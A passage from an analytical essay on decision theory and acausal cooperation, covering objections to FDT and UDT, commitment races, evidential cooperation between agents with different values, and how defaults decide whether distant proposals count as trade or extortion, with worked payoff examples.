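Another commenter on the critique points out that what she should do may depend on what she cares about. Suppose the predictor worked by running a simulation that also saw a bomb, so the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she cares only about what happens to her, she should take the right box, because she has her life to lose if she is real and nothing to lose if she is a simulation that is about to end. Updateless decision theory can't give this answer, because its utility functions rank whole histories of the world and have no place for "me". The compassionate civilisation has a utility function of that kind, so this version of the objection doesn't apply to it. It also never knows for certain what each option will bring, because it can't observe what the builders do.

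MacAskill thinks we can keep what is attractive about FDT by evaluating acts and agents separately. On his view, paying a blackmailer may be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of agent who refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this split because they want to call a decision procedure rational only if it endorses its own use. MacAskill's proposal evaluates everything by its causal effects. Since becoming a refuser would not affect the builders, the compassionate civilisation would have no reason to become one for their benefit, but it would have no reason to comply either.

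### Supposing that a procedure had answered differently

The argument for refusal depends on a claim about what would happen if the agent's procedure paid. A procedure's answer to a given question is as fixed as the result of a sum, so if it in fact refuses, supposing that it pays means supposing something mathematically impossible. Schwarz objects that nobody has a good account of how to do this. In ordinary mathematics, any statement follows from a false one, so if FDT in fact refuses, supposing that it pays would let us derive both that the blackmailer would have written and that she would not have.

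Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account and call this the theory's main drawback compared with CDT, though they regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably impossible. Schwarz also asks whether FDT's answers to other problems would stay the same if it gave a different answer to one. This matters in practice to someone who wants to refuse every threat, because giving in to one extorter does much more damage if it means that the procedure gives in to the others too.

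It can also be unclear whether someone else is using the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two machines are doing the same calculation if the sign means the opposite there of what it means here, and different calculations if it means the same. He thinks nothing in the machines themselves determines which is true. If he is right, nothing determines whether the builders' model of the compassionate civilisation is running the civilisation's decision procedure, and FDT gives no definite advice about the builders.

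MacAskill adds that many predictors don't model anyone's reasoning. One might predict that a person will take one box because she is Scottish, if Scots tend to do that. He thinks FDT would treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, although the appeal of taking one box doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works. Demski replies that FDT's defenders may be content with that recommendation when the prediction is so crude. Builders who know only that evolved civilisations tend to mind suffering would be predicting just as crudely.

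A theory that counts the decisions of everyone who uses the same procedure can also have unwelcome results. Schwarz imagines a man who is sure that having a child would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having the child, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have the child, and he has a much worse life than a follower of CDT in his position. By the same reasoning, an agent whom an extorter is already threatening could refuse and suffer a disaster because the policy of refusal benefits agents elsewhere.

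*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) nevertheless defended FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*, though it still relies on this notion of what depends on a decision procedure. Demski thinks FDT's rivals face a similar problem, since a causal decision theorist who believes that physics is ultimately mathematics must also suppose mathematical impossibilities when she imagines acting differently.

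He also points out that simple cases don't require such suppositions. We can draw a tree of everything that might happen, with a probability for each chance event, and choose the plan with the best average result. UDT recommends this plan, which is why Demski thinks taking the bomb is optimal. But he limits this defence to problems with one player. That includes the case of the blackmailer with the program, whose response to each policy is fixed by the description of the case, but not the case of an extorter who chooses her own policy while thinking about the victim's.

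### Committing first

Builders who punish every refusal lose five buildings each time, but they might gain overall if other civilisations realise how stubborn they are and comply. The table shows what each side would gain or lose compared with no threat. Complying here means putting up the 30 buildings if the civilisation concludes that the builders have adopted the policy of torment.

| | The compassionate civilisation would comply | The compassionate civilisation would refuse |
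|---|---|---|
| **The builders adopt the policy** | Builders +30, compassionate civilisation −20 | Builders −5, compassionate civilisation −200 |
| **The builders make no threat** | 0 each | 0 each |

The civilisation should comply if it takes the builders' policy as fixed, but the builders should make no threat if they take its refusal as fixed. Each side would therefore like to commit first and leave the other to adjust, like a driver in a game of Chicken who throws his steering wheel out of the window. If both commit, the animals suffer and the builders get nothing.

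Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who choose purely by expected consequences are prone to this kind of race. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats however those threats arose. "First" refers to the order of an agent's reasoning rather than to clock time, because each agent learns about the others as it thinks and adjusts to the commitments it has learned about so far. Two civilisations with no contact can therefore race each other, and the one that thinks longer about the other before settling its own policy is more likely to give way.

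An agent therefore has a motive to make commitments before it understands its situation. In Kokotajlo's view, becoming updateless doesn't remove this motive, because it amounts to making a great many commitments at once, and the agent still has to decide how much to think first. He recalls resolving to be updateless from then on when he first learned about the idea, and he is now glad that he was unable to commit himself to anything.

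*The Commitment Races problem* describes how two agents who are determined not to be bullied, and who commit early to punishing bullies severely, might end up at war because they define bullying differently. One thinks it means demanding more than Nash's bargaining solution, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have gained. Suppose each could gain at most 10 units, and every unit the first agent takes beyond 5 means 2 fewer for the second. Nash's solution gives them 5 and 10, the split with the largest product, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 6.7 each. If the first agent insists on 6.7 and the second on 10, each regards the other as the extorter and neither will back down. Kokotajlo isn't certain such races are a serious danger, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

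One proposed solution is for an agent to avoid learning what the other agent has committed to. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligent AI could resist being influenced by the other side's commitments if it made its own commitment before simulating them. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, leaving only the hope that the scheme might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster. Even an agent that can stay ignorant has to choose a commitment that won't clash with one another agent has made in equal ignorance.

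Another suggestion is to choose a policy that gives other agents their best result when they behave fairly. The compassionate civilisation might put up buildings for builders who switched to machines, but none for those who threatened torment. Builders who foresaw this would do best by switching. But the two sides would need similar ideas of what is fair, and the builders would have to predict the policy accurately.

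Refusal may be easier to commit to than extortion when there is no contact. The compassionate civilisation can resolve to reward no threats before thinking about any particular extorter, whereas the builders first have to work out that some civilisations care about distant suffering and could guess what the builders want. The compassionate civilisation could therefore be first, in Kokotajlo's sense. However, the builders might resolve at the outset to punish anyone who refuses them, and work out the details later. If both sides hold firm, the builders give up only five buildings, while the compassionate civilisation ends up with the 200 units of suffering it most wanted to prevent.

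## Do agents with different values decide alike?

ECL might still protect the animals that refusing threats can't help, but only if an agent's choice is evidence about what agents with other values will choose. This also depends on how strongly her choice correlates with the choices of agents who share her values, because they would be making the same sacrifice.

### Adding up both groups

In the earlier example, one civilisation cares about suffering but cuts down ancient forests for fuel, and another cares about the forests but works its animals hard. By the earlier rule for two agents, each should avoid harming what the other values when d × b is greater than c. A large world may contain many civilisations of both kinds. When one that cares about suffering leaves its forests standing, it has to work harder for fuel and has fewer resources left to relieve suffering at home. Every civilisation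 that cares about suffering wherever it occurs counts this as a loss of c.

Suppose that n_same other civilisations share the deciding civilisation's values and that n_diff civilisations care about forests instead. If it spares the forests, this raises the probability of similar restraint by d_same for each civilisation that shares its values, and by d_diff for each forest lover. Under EDT, sparing pays when

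n_diff × d_diff × b > (1 + n_same × d_same) × c.

The left side is what the civilisation can expect to gain from forest lovers who spare their animals. On the right, the 1 stands for the civilisation's own sacrifice, and the rest stands for the sacrifices of others who share its values and make the same choice.

As an illustration, let there be 1,000 civilisations of each kind, with b = 3, c = 1 and d_same = 0.5.

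| d_diff | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does sparing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 300 | 501 | No |
| **0.2** | 600 | 501 | Yes |

The break-even point is about 0.167. When the groups are large and equal in size, the civilisation's own sacrifice hardly matters, and sparing is worthwhile roughly when d_diff/d_same is greater than c/b. Sparing can therefore be worthwhile even if both correlations are weak. With d_same at 0.05 and d_diff at 0.02, it is still better, by 60 to 51. The argument fails when d_diff is too small relative to d_same. If d_diff is a third of d_same, the benefit must be more than three times the cost, and if it is a tenth, more than ten times.

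The forest lovers have to gain too, or they won't reciprocate. Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, derives a formula for when two groups facing very different decisions can make a deal that benefits both. The rule above already gives a condition of this kind, if the groups are large and can choose how much to spare. Let r be the ratio d_diff/d_same, the same for both groups. There are N₁ civilisations that mind suffering, each sparing x units of forest, and N₂ forest lovers, each preventing y units of suffering. Every unit costs the giver c and is worth b to the other group. Then:

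- those who mind suffering gain if N₂ × r × b × y > N₁ × c × x, and
- the forest lovers gain if N₁ × r × b × x > N₂ × c × y.

Multiplying the two conditions cancels the group sizes and the amounts, leaving r × b > c. If that holds, some pair of amounts benefits both groups, however rare one of them is. But each member of the rarer group has to do more. With 1,000 civilisations that mind suffering, 100,000 that love forests, r = 0.5, b = 3 and c = 1, each of the 1,000 must spare between 67 and 150 times as much as each forest lover does.

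In practice, b may depend on who else exists. A participant in the discussion of *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs* points out that an agent can probably do more for cooperators as a whole when those cooperators have more varied values. In some models, this effect is strong enough to change whether having many like-minded agents favours cooperating or defecting.

### Different aims, same reasoning

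Oesterheld argues that our decisions correlate with those of agents whose values differ from ours, at least when the decision is whether to cooperate. He treats instrumental rationality, an agent's skill in choosing means to its ends, as independent of what those ends are. This is plausible here because the argument that "those who decide as I do will do likewise" doesn't depend on whether an agent cares about forests or suffering. A civilisation that finds the argument convincing therefore has some reason to think that civilisations with different values will too.

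He also considers the possibility that we correlate only with close copies of ourselves. Cooperation would then be pointless, because the copies already want what we want and we would only need to coordinate with them. The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) similarly dismisses our influence on exact copies as irrelevant to what we should do. That is right if only copies correlate with us. But if agents with other values do too, the copies matter a great deal, because each one that acts as we do adds to the loss on the right-hand side.

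Because rationality and values are independent, an agent could combine our way of deciding with any aims. But we can't infer from this how many agents do, or that d_diff is close to d_same.

The two correlations also have a clear meaning only under EDT, where each is a difference between the agent's own conditional probabilities. A commenter on the FAQ remarks that an agent could in principle practise ECL with a rock, if she thought the rock more likely to fall given one of her choices than given another. FDT instead requires a logical connection between the two decisions. Nguyen and Aldred say that no clear formal account extends this from exact copies to near-copies, and they cite Sylvester Kollin's argument that FDT might not recommend the broad cooperation its supporters want.

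Some correlations might be negative, a possibility Oesterheld discusses separately. Since d_diff is an average, agents who tend to do the opposite of what we do pull it down. If 600 forest lovers become 0.3 more likely to spare and 400 become 0.3 less likely, the average is only 0.06. A negative correlation with agents who share our values would instead favor sparing, because it would reduce how much our own values lose when we spare. It is harder to see why negative correlations would be common, though. An agent who reliably does the opposite of what we do has to follow our reasoning nearly to the end and then depart from it, whereas an agent who finds the same argument convincing only has to act on it.

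The correlation must also concern the decision at issue. Two civilisations may both build in stone, so each one's choice of material is evidence about the other's, but this gives neither a reason to spare anything. A civilisation may also resemble many causal decision theorists in most of its choices. But if it spares the forests because of what that choice indicates about others, the choice is evidence mainly about agents who reason the same way. A participant in the FAQ's discussion adds that if you know you and another agent were alike until you started practising ECL and the other didn't, you may have broken the correlation by taking it into account.

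### Shared origins

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that ECL should change what humans or early AI systems do, and thinks the same is probably true of advanced superintelligences. He sketches a model in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. For example, if d_diff were a fiftieth of d_same and the groups were the same size, cooperation would be worthwhile only if the benefit were more than fifty times the loss.

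Jim Buhler reaches a similar conclusion in an earlier essay, *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), by asking why two agents would decide alike. He accepts that anyone should in theory practise ECL but denies that it gives people a reason to change their plans. He argues that the two agents must share a decision theory, have met compatible evidence, and process information alike, so that the same evidence leads them to the same beliefs about whether their decisions match. Buhler warns that the essay doesn't necessarily reflect his current views.

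Buhler thinks agents rarely come to meet all these conditions independently. When two animals look and behave exactly alike, the usual explanation is common ancestry, and he expects matching decisions to have a similar explanation, such as shared genes, experiences or mental architecture. These also shape what an agent values, so the agents who decide as we do will mostly share our values.

Buhler gives the example of Alice, who plays two prisoner's dilemmas after lunch, one against her pre-lunch self and one against a superrational agent picked at random from the multiverse. He expects us to bet confidently that her pre-lunch self is the one who decides as she does. Even that match is uncertain, because Alice might respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or on who presented it. Buhler says that on an ambitious day he would work through the conditions for a match and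 calculate what to do, but on another day he would assume there was no match and defect.

The fragility is a smaller problem for ECL than the claim about origins. If a change of mood is enough to break Alice's correlation with herself, it lowers both d_same and d_diff, but sparing depends mainly on the ratio between them, which the claim about origins would lower. That claim needs some adjustment for agents who have never had any contact. Two civilisations beyond each other's horizons have no common ancestor, so any similarity in their values or reasoning arose independently. Buhler could reply that similar conditions tend to produce both similar values and similar reasoning. His argument applies unchanged on the many-worlds interpretation, where branches share a past.

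Alice's bet also compares only one earlier self with one stranger, but there may be far more strangers. Some of the agents correlated with her may have histories very similar to hers, while others may have arrived at her way of reasoning independently.

| | Number of agents | Increase in each one's probability of sparing | Share with Alice's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Similar history** | 1,000 | 0.5 | 90% |
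| **Independent origin** | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 10% |

If Alice spares others, she can expect 550 more agents with her values to do the same (450 with similar histories and 100 strangers), along with 950 more with other values (50 and 900). Counting her own sacrifice, sparing pays if b is more than about 0.58c. That threshold rises to about 3.3c if there are only 100,000 strangers, and to about 7.7c if there are 10,000. These numbers are invented, but they show what the disagreement depends on. Oesterheld's case is strong if a great many independent reasoners are each slightly correlated with us, but it fails if the correlation with strangers is zero, or so small that our near-duplicates outweigh them all.

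Buhler's main objection, though, is that we can't tell what the correlated agents with other values want. Each took one of a few narrow paths to reasoning like Alice, so they aren't a random sample of agents across the multiverse, and he would be surprised if they had the same mix of values as superrational agents in general. To find out what they value, Alice would need extremely accurate simulations that tracked the effects of tiny differences, and she would probably do more good by using those resources for her original aims. He concludes that she is much more likely to help agents who do nothing for her than to gain from a trade.

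This objection is stronger against helping distant agents than against avoiding harm to them. Making something for them requires knowing their tastes, but avoiding harm requires knowing much less if, as Oesterheld suggests, nearly everyone dislikes suffering, war and extinction. However, this suggestion gives no new guidance to an agent who already minds suffering, and an agent who doesn't must still estimate how many of the agents correlated with it mind suffering.

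### Committing in general terms

Nguyen and Aldred published their FAQ almost two years before DiGiovanni's essay, so it answers only earlier versions of the worry. They accept that agents may fall into several clusters by how they make decisions, with each agent's decisions correlated only with those of others in its cluster. They add that the values within a narrow cluster might still roughly represent those of a larger group, such as all evolved civilisations and their digital descendants. Buhler rejects this assumption, and neither side offers much evidence.

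They also allow for influence that runs only one way. In their example, Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Charlie's, and Charlie's about Alice's. They think Alice should help Charlie. If each of the three helps the person whose choice is evidence about their own, then Bob helps Alice, and her choice is evidence about whether he does. An agent may therefore have to help someone even though its own choice is no evidence about theirs.

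Their most developed reply concerns agents whose options look nothing alike. The builders choose between animals and machines, while the compassionate civilisation decides whether to put up buildings it doesn't want, so it is unclear which acts correspond. Even "doing nothing" can mean different things to different agents. Nguyen and Aldred mention an argument in unpublished work that this problem is bad enough to make ECL irrelevant. They are more optimistic, because every agent can consider the same general commitment to do its best, from then on, to benefit the combined values of those it practises ECL with. If all the agents are in roughly the same position when they consider this commitment, one agent making it is evidence that others do too, whatever their later options are.

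If this works, it brings d_diff closer to d_same, because the question is the same for everyone and doesn't mention any particular values. A critic in the discussion calls the claim a huge crux and doubts it. Suppose the builders make the commitment today and have to choose between animals and machines a century later. If they think it over afresh and choose machines, their choice is evidence about civilisations facing such a choice at that later stage. It may not be evidence that anyone made the commitment a century earlier, in which case it can't secure the commitment's benefits. The critic finds this confusing and isn't confident about it.

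The objection wouldn't apply to an agent that could bind itself so that its later acts carried out the earlier decision. People mostly can't do this, so the critic considers cruder methods, such as joining communities with other values in the hope of coming to share them. But the critic is wary of changing values irreversibly because of an argument with so many doubtful steps. An ideal agent could arrange to change back if the argument turned out to be confused. Also, the more specific the method, the fewer agents elsewhere will face the same decision.

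Nguyen and Aldred think that such difficulties reduce but don't eliminate the value of acting on ECL. They report that Oesterheld, in conversation, compared the benefit of acting on ECL to multiplying by 1.5 to 5 the resources of the agents who share his values and whose decisions correlate strongly with his. An estimate that high would be right only if his decisions also correlate substantially with those of agents who have different values.

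### Experiments with people

There is a little evidence about whether people reason superrationally. In 1983, Hofstadter ran a prisoner's dilemma with twenty friends and colleagues. Each sent in one choice, which counted against all 19 others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Fourteen players defected and six cooperated. The defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15 each. If all twenty had cooperated, everyone would have earned $57.

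The result counts against Hofstadter's hope that intelligent people would converge on a single answer, but it is almost no evidence of how strongly their choices were correlated. Each of the six cooperators had 5 cooperators among the other 19 players, and each defector had 6. The difference in these proportions is −1/19, as it would be for any split short of unanimity. Measuring a correlation requires many groups. Suppose that in half of them each player cooperates with probability 0.2, and in the other half 0.6, perhaps because of how the experimenter explains the game. A player who doesn't know which sort of group she is in should then think another player 50 per cent likely to cooperate if she does, and 33 per cent likely if she doesn't, so d is about 0.17.

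In a larger experiment, published in 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had Princeton students play a series of one-off games on a computer, against a different opponent each time. Some of the games were prisoner's dilemmas. In these, the students cooperated 3 per cent of the time when they knew that the opponent had defected, 16 per cent when they knew that the opponent had cooperated, and 37 per cent when they didn't know what the opponent had done.

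Someone who follows CDT and cares only about her own winnings would defect in all three cases. The students' choices fit superrational reasoning better, since a player who knows what her opponent has done can no longer treat her own choice as evidence about it. But some students may not have thought through what they would do in each case, and others may have wanted to be decent to an opponent who might be decent to them. Shafir and Tversky themselves suggested that people can act as if their choice influenced the opponent's without believing that it does.

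Neither experiment compares d_same with d_diff. Each player wanted money for themselves, so in one sense their aims differed, but all were human and most came from the same academic culture. If they did decide alike, Buhler would attribute that to their shared origins. There is also little sign of a strong general tendency towards superrationality that other evolved species might share. Oesterheld himself says superrationality matters little between people on Earth partly because it did not evolve strongly here.

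A better experiment would vary values and ways of reasoning separately. An experimenter could recruit many groups, each including people with opposed moral aims, and give each group different arguments to read. Each person would then decide whether to give up part of a donation to their own cause so that the other side's cause would receive a larger donation. If an argument that made people on one side more generous also made people on the other side more generous, d_diff would be positive. Comparing pairs of people on the same side with pairs on opposite sides would show how far d_diff fell short of d_same.

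AI systems would allow more tightly controlled tests. One participant in the FAQ's discussion suggests using tests of decision-theoretic reasoning to study how such systems' views and behaviour change under different conditions. Researchers could give copies of one model different goals and see whether their choices were still correlated. If the correlation disappeared, that would support DiGiovanni's view. If it remained, different goals alone would not be enough to break it, but copies of one model necessarily share an origin. Models that different developers had trained separately would be a harder test, though they too would have learned largely from human writing.

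## What would have happened without a deal?

Even if agents with different values decide alike and each resolves to spare the others, they still have to know what counts as sparing. Whether an agent spares, harms or extorts another depends on the default, which is the outcome if nobody makes a deal or a threat. Neighbours can often find a default in their shared history, customs or property law. Agents who have never been in contact have none of these, and the same proposal can be an offer under one default and a threat under another.

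### The staple factory

An agent values only staples and has made 10 in its own room. In a room it can never reach, a factory turns out 5 more as a by-product. The owners don't care about staples. They could stop making them by altering the machinery, which would cost them 1 unit. (Assume that their units count for as much as the agent's.)

If the default is an empty room, where the factory never existed, stopping does the agent no harm, because its utility is 10 either way. No outcome is worse for the agent than this default. Compared with the factory's ordinary conduct, however, stopping lowers the agent's utility from 15 to 10.

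Now suppose the owners resolve to stop unless they predict the agent will do them a favour. The favour is worth 2 units to them and leaves the agent with 2 fewer staples.

| | Agent's utility | Owners' gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| **The factory runs and the agent does nothing for the owners** | 15 | 0 |
| **The factory runs and the agent does the favour** | 13 | +2 |
| **The factory stops and the agent does nothing for the owners** | 10 | −1 |

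If the default is that the factory runs as usual, this meets all four of Armstrong's conditions for extortion. The owners most want the favour, but would rather run the factory as usual than stop it. The agent prefers the 15 staples it has by default to the 13 it would have after doing the favour or the 10 it would have if the factory stopped. If the default is an empty room, the agent gets 13 staples instead of 10, because the owners have provided 5 staples in exchange for a favour that uses up 2.

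This is awkward for the claim in *Acausal trade* that only utility functions with a negative side can be extorted, since a count of staples is the standard example of a function without one. Armstrong could reply that the agent is only getting a bad deal, which he accepts can happen to anyone, but whether this is a bad deal or extortion depends on the default.

The claim follows from the definitions for any default, as long as we use the same one throughout. A victim of extortion prefers the default to having the threat carried out. If the extorter is causally disconnected from the victim, carrying out the threat is a distant act that lowers the victim's utility below the default, so the victim's utility function has a negative side relative to that default. The choice of default affects how many agents are safe. If the default is an empty room, agents who count staples or different tunes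 are safe. If the default is what strangers ordinarily do, anyone who benefits from it can be threatened with losing the benefit. Only agents whose utility distant events can't affect, such as one who counts only the staples in its own room, are safe whatever strangers ordinarily do.

How the builders' conduct looks also depends on the default. If the default is an empty region, their animals' 60 units of suffering are already a harm, and any buildings the compassionate civilisation puts up to end it resemble giving in to extortion. If the default is the builders' ordinary conduct, switching to machines is a favour worth 60 units. The builders aren't extorters in Armstrong's sense on either default, because working the animals benefits them even without a deal.

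### Disputed defaults

People who share a planet, and often a legal system, also disagree about defaults. In the Cuban missile crisis, one of Armstrong's examples, the Americans thought the default was that Cuba had no nuclear missiles, and saw the Soviet Union as recklessly violating it. The Soviet Union thought the default was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Once the American blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the default seemed to be nuclear war. Almost nothing either side demanded would then count as extortion, because almost anything was better than nuclear war.

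In another example, a company wants to cut pay. The union says that decent pay is long-standing company policy, and the managers reply that the company has always been profitable and that its industry is now in decline. Each side describes the past accurately but chooses different parts of it. Negotiators may also try to change what counts as the default while they talk. For example, a general who says he may not be able to control his army once it arrives is presenting a threat as something that will happen by itself.

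Armstrong's purest case of blackmail is a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them back to the couple for a large sum. Suppose the couple just happened to be in the background of a picture of someone else. The photographer could then claim to be doing them a service by suppressing the picture for a reasonable fee. Or suppose he spends his time where such couples meet, hoping for extra income. Perhaps he doesn't do this deliberately, but photographers who work elsewhere can't make a living and change jobs, so only those who work near such places remain. It is hard to say at what point he becomes a blackmailer.

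A default may also be an outcome that neither side would allow. If one person has all the water and another has all the food, both will die unless they trade, so their deaths are an odd baseline for a fair exchange. A default can also be unfair. Armstrong notes that many boycotts during the American civil rights movement would count as extortion under some defaults, although the protesters were demanding fair treatment.

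In a related forum discussion, one participant considers a bystander who demands $1,000 to save a drowning child. This looks like extortion, even though the child would drown if the bystander did nothing. The participant explains that people ought to save drowning children, so rescue is the default. Someone else suggests assigning rights so that people don't have to negotiate afterwards just to correct a bad assignment. Both suggestions make sense within a society, but between disconnected agents the first would require a shared morality, and the second would require someone to know what the agents would have agreed to.

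### The test by known policy

Others in these discussions propose a test that doesn't depend on custom or morality. A proposal is extortion if its target does better by being known to refuse such proposals, and trade if the target does better by being known to accept them.

The factory's owners would lose 1 unit by stopping the by-product, so they have no reason to stop if they foresee a refusal. An agent known to refuse therefore keeps its 15 staples, while one known to accept has 13. Now suppose the demand is the same, but stopping would save the owners 1 unit because the by-product takes some effort to make. If they foresee a refusal, they will stop and leave the agent with 10 staples, so the agent does better if they know it will pay.

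| | Target's utility if known to refuse | Target's utility if known to accept | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owners who would lose by stopping** | 15 | 13 | Extortion |
| **Owners who would gain by stopping** | 10 | 13 | Trade |
| **Builders who would torment animals only to get buildings** | 0 | −20 | Extortion |
| **Builders who use animals because it suits them** | −60 | −20 | Trade |

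The participant who explains the test accepts results like the one in the last row, though it may seem too kind to the builders. If someone is going to hit you anyway, you may want the option of paying them a little to hit you less hard. The test also separates threats from misfortunes. Rain, for example, makes people carry umbrellas, but whether it rains doesn't depend on how they would respond to it.

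One participant objects that asking what would have happened if the target had a different reputation is just another way of choosing a default. The reply is that this question is at least about how others respond to the target, whereas starting from defaults would draw attention to norms. The reply seems right, but the question can be hard to answer.

It isn't clear, for example, how far back the test should look. If the builders have already resolved to punish every refusal, the compassionate civilisation does better if it is known to accept, so the test classifies their demand as trade. We could instead ask whether the builders would have made that resolution if they had expected refusal. If not, the demand is extortion. A participant raises a similar worry about agents who alter themselves to enjoy doing harm, so that their threats look like offers, and answers that these agents would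 have had no reason to do this unless they already expected their victims to respond to incentives. To apply the test to disconnected agents, we would have to know why each came to have its preferences.

The result also depends on which proposals count as "such proposals". The agent in the staple example can't see whether its distant factory would lose or gain by stopping. If a fraction x of such factories would gain, an agent known to refuse can expect 15 − 5x staples, while one known to accept gets 13. Refusing is better when x is below 0.4. A demand that looks the same to the agent is therefore extortion if 30 per cent of factories would gain by stopping and trade if 50 per cent would.

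The test also fails to separate extortion from hard bargaining. Suppose the owners would gain 1 unit by stopping but demand 4 staples' worth of favours to continue. The agent would have 11 staples if it paid and 10 if they stopped. But if the owners knew that the agent refused to pay more than 3, they might ask for 3 and leave it with 12. The agent does better if it is known to refuse demands for 4, so the test counts such a demand as extortion, even though both sides would gain if the agent paid. The participant who explains the test would like trading partners not to commit themselves to taking 90 per cent of the gains, but working out what share they should take requires a theory of bargaining.

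### Threats in Nash's bargaining theory

In a formal bargaining problem, the default is called the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. Nash's solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over this point. If the factory keeps running whether or not there is a deal, the disagreement point is (15, 0), with the agent's utility first. The owners then have nothing to offer, so the agent gives them nothing. If the factory stops without a deal, the disagreement point is (10, −1). A favour worth t leaves the agent with 15 − t and the owners with t, so the product is (5 − t)(t + 1). This is largest when t = 2, which is the favour the owners demanded.

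The owners would prefer the second disagreement point, and they can bring it about by committing to stop. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his theory to such cases. Each party first chooses a threat, which it will carry out if they don't agree. The two threats set the disagreement point, and Nash's solution then determines what each party receives, given that point. Each party therefore chooses its threat for its effect on the bargain, and at equilibrium neither can get a better bargain by changing its threat.

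When a transfer raises the recipient's utility by as much as it lowers the giver's, a threat earns the threatener (L − k)/2, where L and k are the utility that the victim and the threatener would lose if it were carried out. Here L = 5 and k = 1, so the owners get 2. If the agent had been able to make an equally effective threat, the two threats would have cancelled out and neither side would have transferred anything. One axiom behind Nash's solution is that removing some of a player's strategies can't make that player better off, so having more ways to do damage never makes a party worse off.

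Threats can leave someone worse off with an agreement than they would be with no agreement and no threats. Treutlein illustrates this with a game in which one player chooses a row and the other a column. Each cell shows the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

The bottom row is better for the row player whatever the column player does, and the column player's best response is the middle column, so without an agreement they get 3 each. If that outcome is the disagreement point, Nash's solution gives them 4 each. But the column player can threaten to choose the right column, which would lower the row player's payoff from 3 to −3 and the column player's only from 3 to 2. With (−3, 2) as the disagreement point, the solution gives the column player 4.75 and the row player 2.5, which is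 less than the 3 the row player would have got without bargaining.

Nash assumed that the parties could discuss the situation and make an enforceable agreement. He also needed them to be bound by their threats, since the column player would otherwise reconsider once negotiations had failed. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) give the theory what they consider a more solid foundation and extend it to two players who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in this setting than in Nash's one-off game. Their result doesn't help disconnected agents, because those agents can't sign contracts.

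The book *Credible Threats in Negotiations* treats the situation where nobody can make threats as the natural benchmark for negotiations where threats are possible. This works for a union and an employer because a strike is a recognisable departure from normal work. It helps less with the factory, where the parties can dispute whether stopping is a threat or just the end of a favour.

Armstrong suggests in *Acausal trade* that some agents will join a trading network only if they gain from it and treat "no trade" as their disagreement point. But agents still have to work out what the others would do without a trade. The owners might run the factory, stop it, or make a deal with someone else.

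### Dependency equilibria

Treutlein's model of ECL faces the same problem in a setting where nobody makes explicit offers or threats. It has a large number of players in separate universes. Each has a type, which consists of its values and circumstances, and can only assign probabilities to the types of the others. If there are n players, the expected utility of a player of type t is

uₜ,ₜ + (n − 1) Σ p(t′ | t) uₜ′,ₜ.

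Here p(t′ | t) is the probability the player assigns to any other player being of type t′, and uₜ′,ₜ is the utility a player of type t′ produces for a player of type t. The first term is the utility the player produces for itself, and when n is large it is negligible compared with what the others produce. The model assumes separable utilities, so it doesn't cover agents who care about averages or about the number of different tunes.

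The obvious default in this model is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player could do better by changing only its own action. With separable utilities, each player then pursues its own values in its own universe. But a Nash equilibrium treats the others' actions as fixed, so it can't represent the reasoning behind ECL. Treutlein instead uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium. This is a joint belief about what all the players will do, under which each player's action has the highest expected utility when each option is evaluated conditional on taking it.

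Take again the civilisation that minds suffering and the one that loves forests. Each loses 1 if it spares the other's values, and gains 10 if its own values are spared. Suppose both are nearly certain that they will both spare, and think that if either doesn't, the other won't either. Each then expects 9 conditional on sparing and 0 conditional on not sparing. Mutual sparing is therefore a dependency equilibrium, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium. If they instead believe that their choices are independent, the only dependency equilibrium is that neither spares.

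Treutlein generalises a folk theorem of Spohn's, under which any outcome that is better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. The players need only believe that if one of them departed from the compromise, the others would go back to pursuing their own aims. Evidential reasoners could therefore arrive at Nash's bargaining solution, among other outcomes, with everyone pursuing their own aims as the default.

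The solution based on threats is also a dependency equilibrium, even when it leaves someone worse off than a Nash equilibrium. In the staple example, suppose both sides believe that the factory will run if the agent pays by doing the favour and stop if it doesn't. The agent then expects 13 staples if it pays and 10 if it refuses. The owners expect 2 if they run the factory and −1 if they stop it. Payment is therefore a dependency equilibrium. If both sides instead think their choices are independent, the factory running without payment is also a dependency equilibrium. The folk theorem therefore shows that cooperation is consistent with evidential reasoning, but it gives the agent no reason to expect one of these outcomes over the other.

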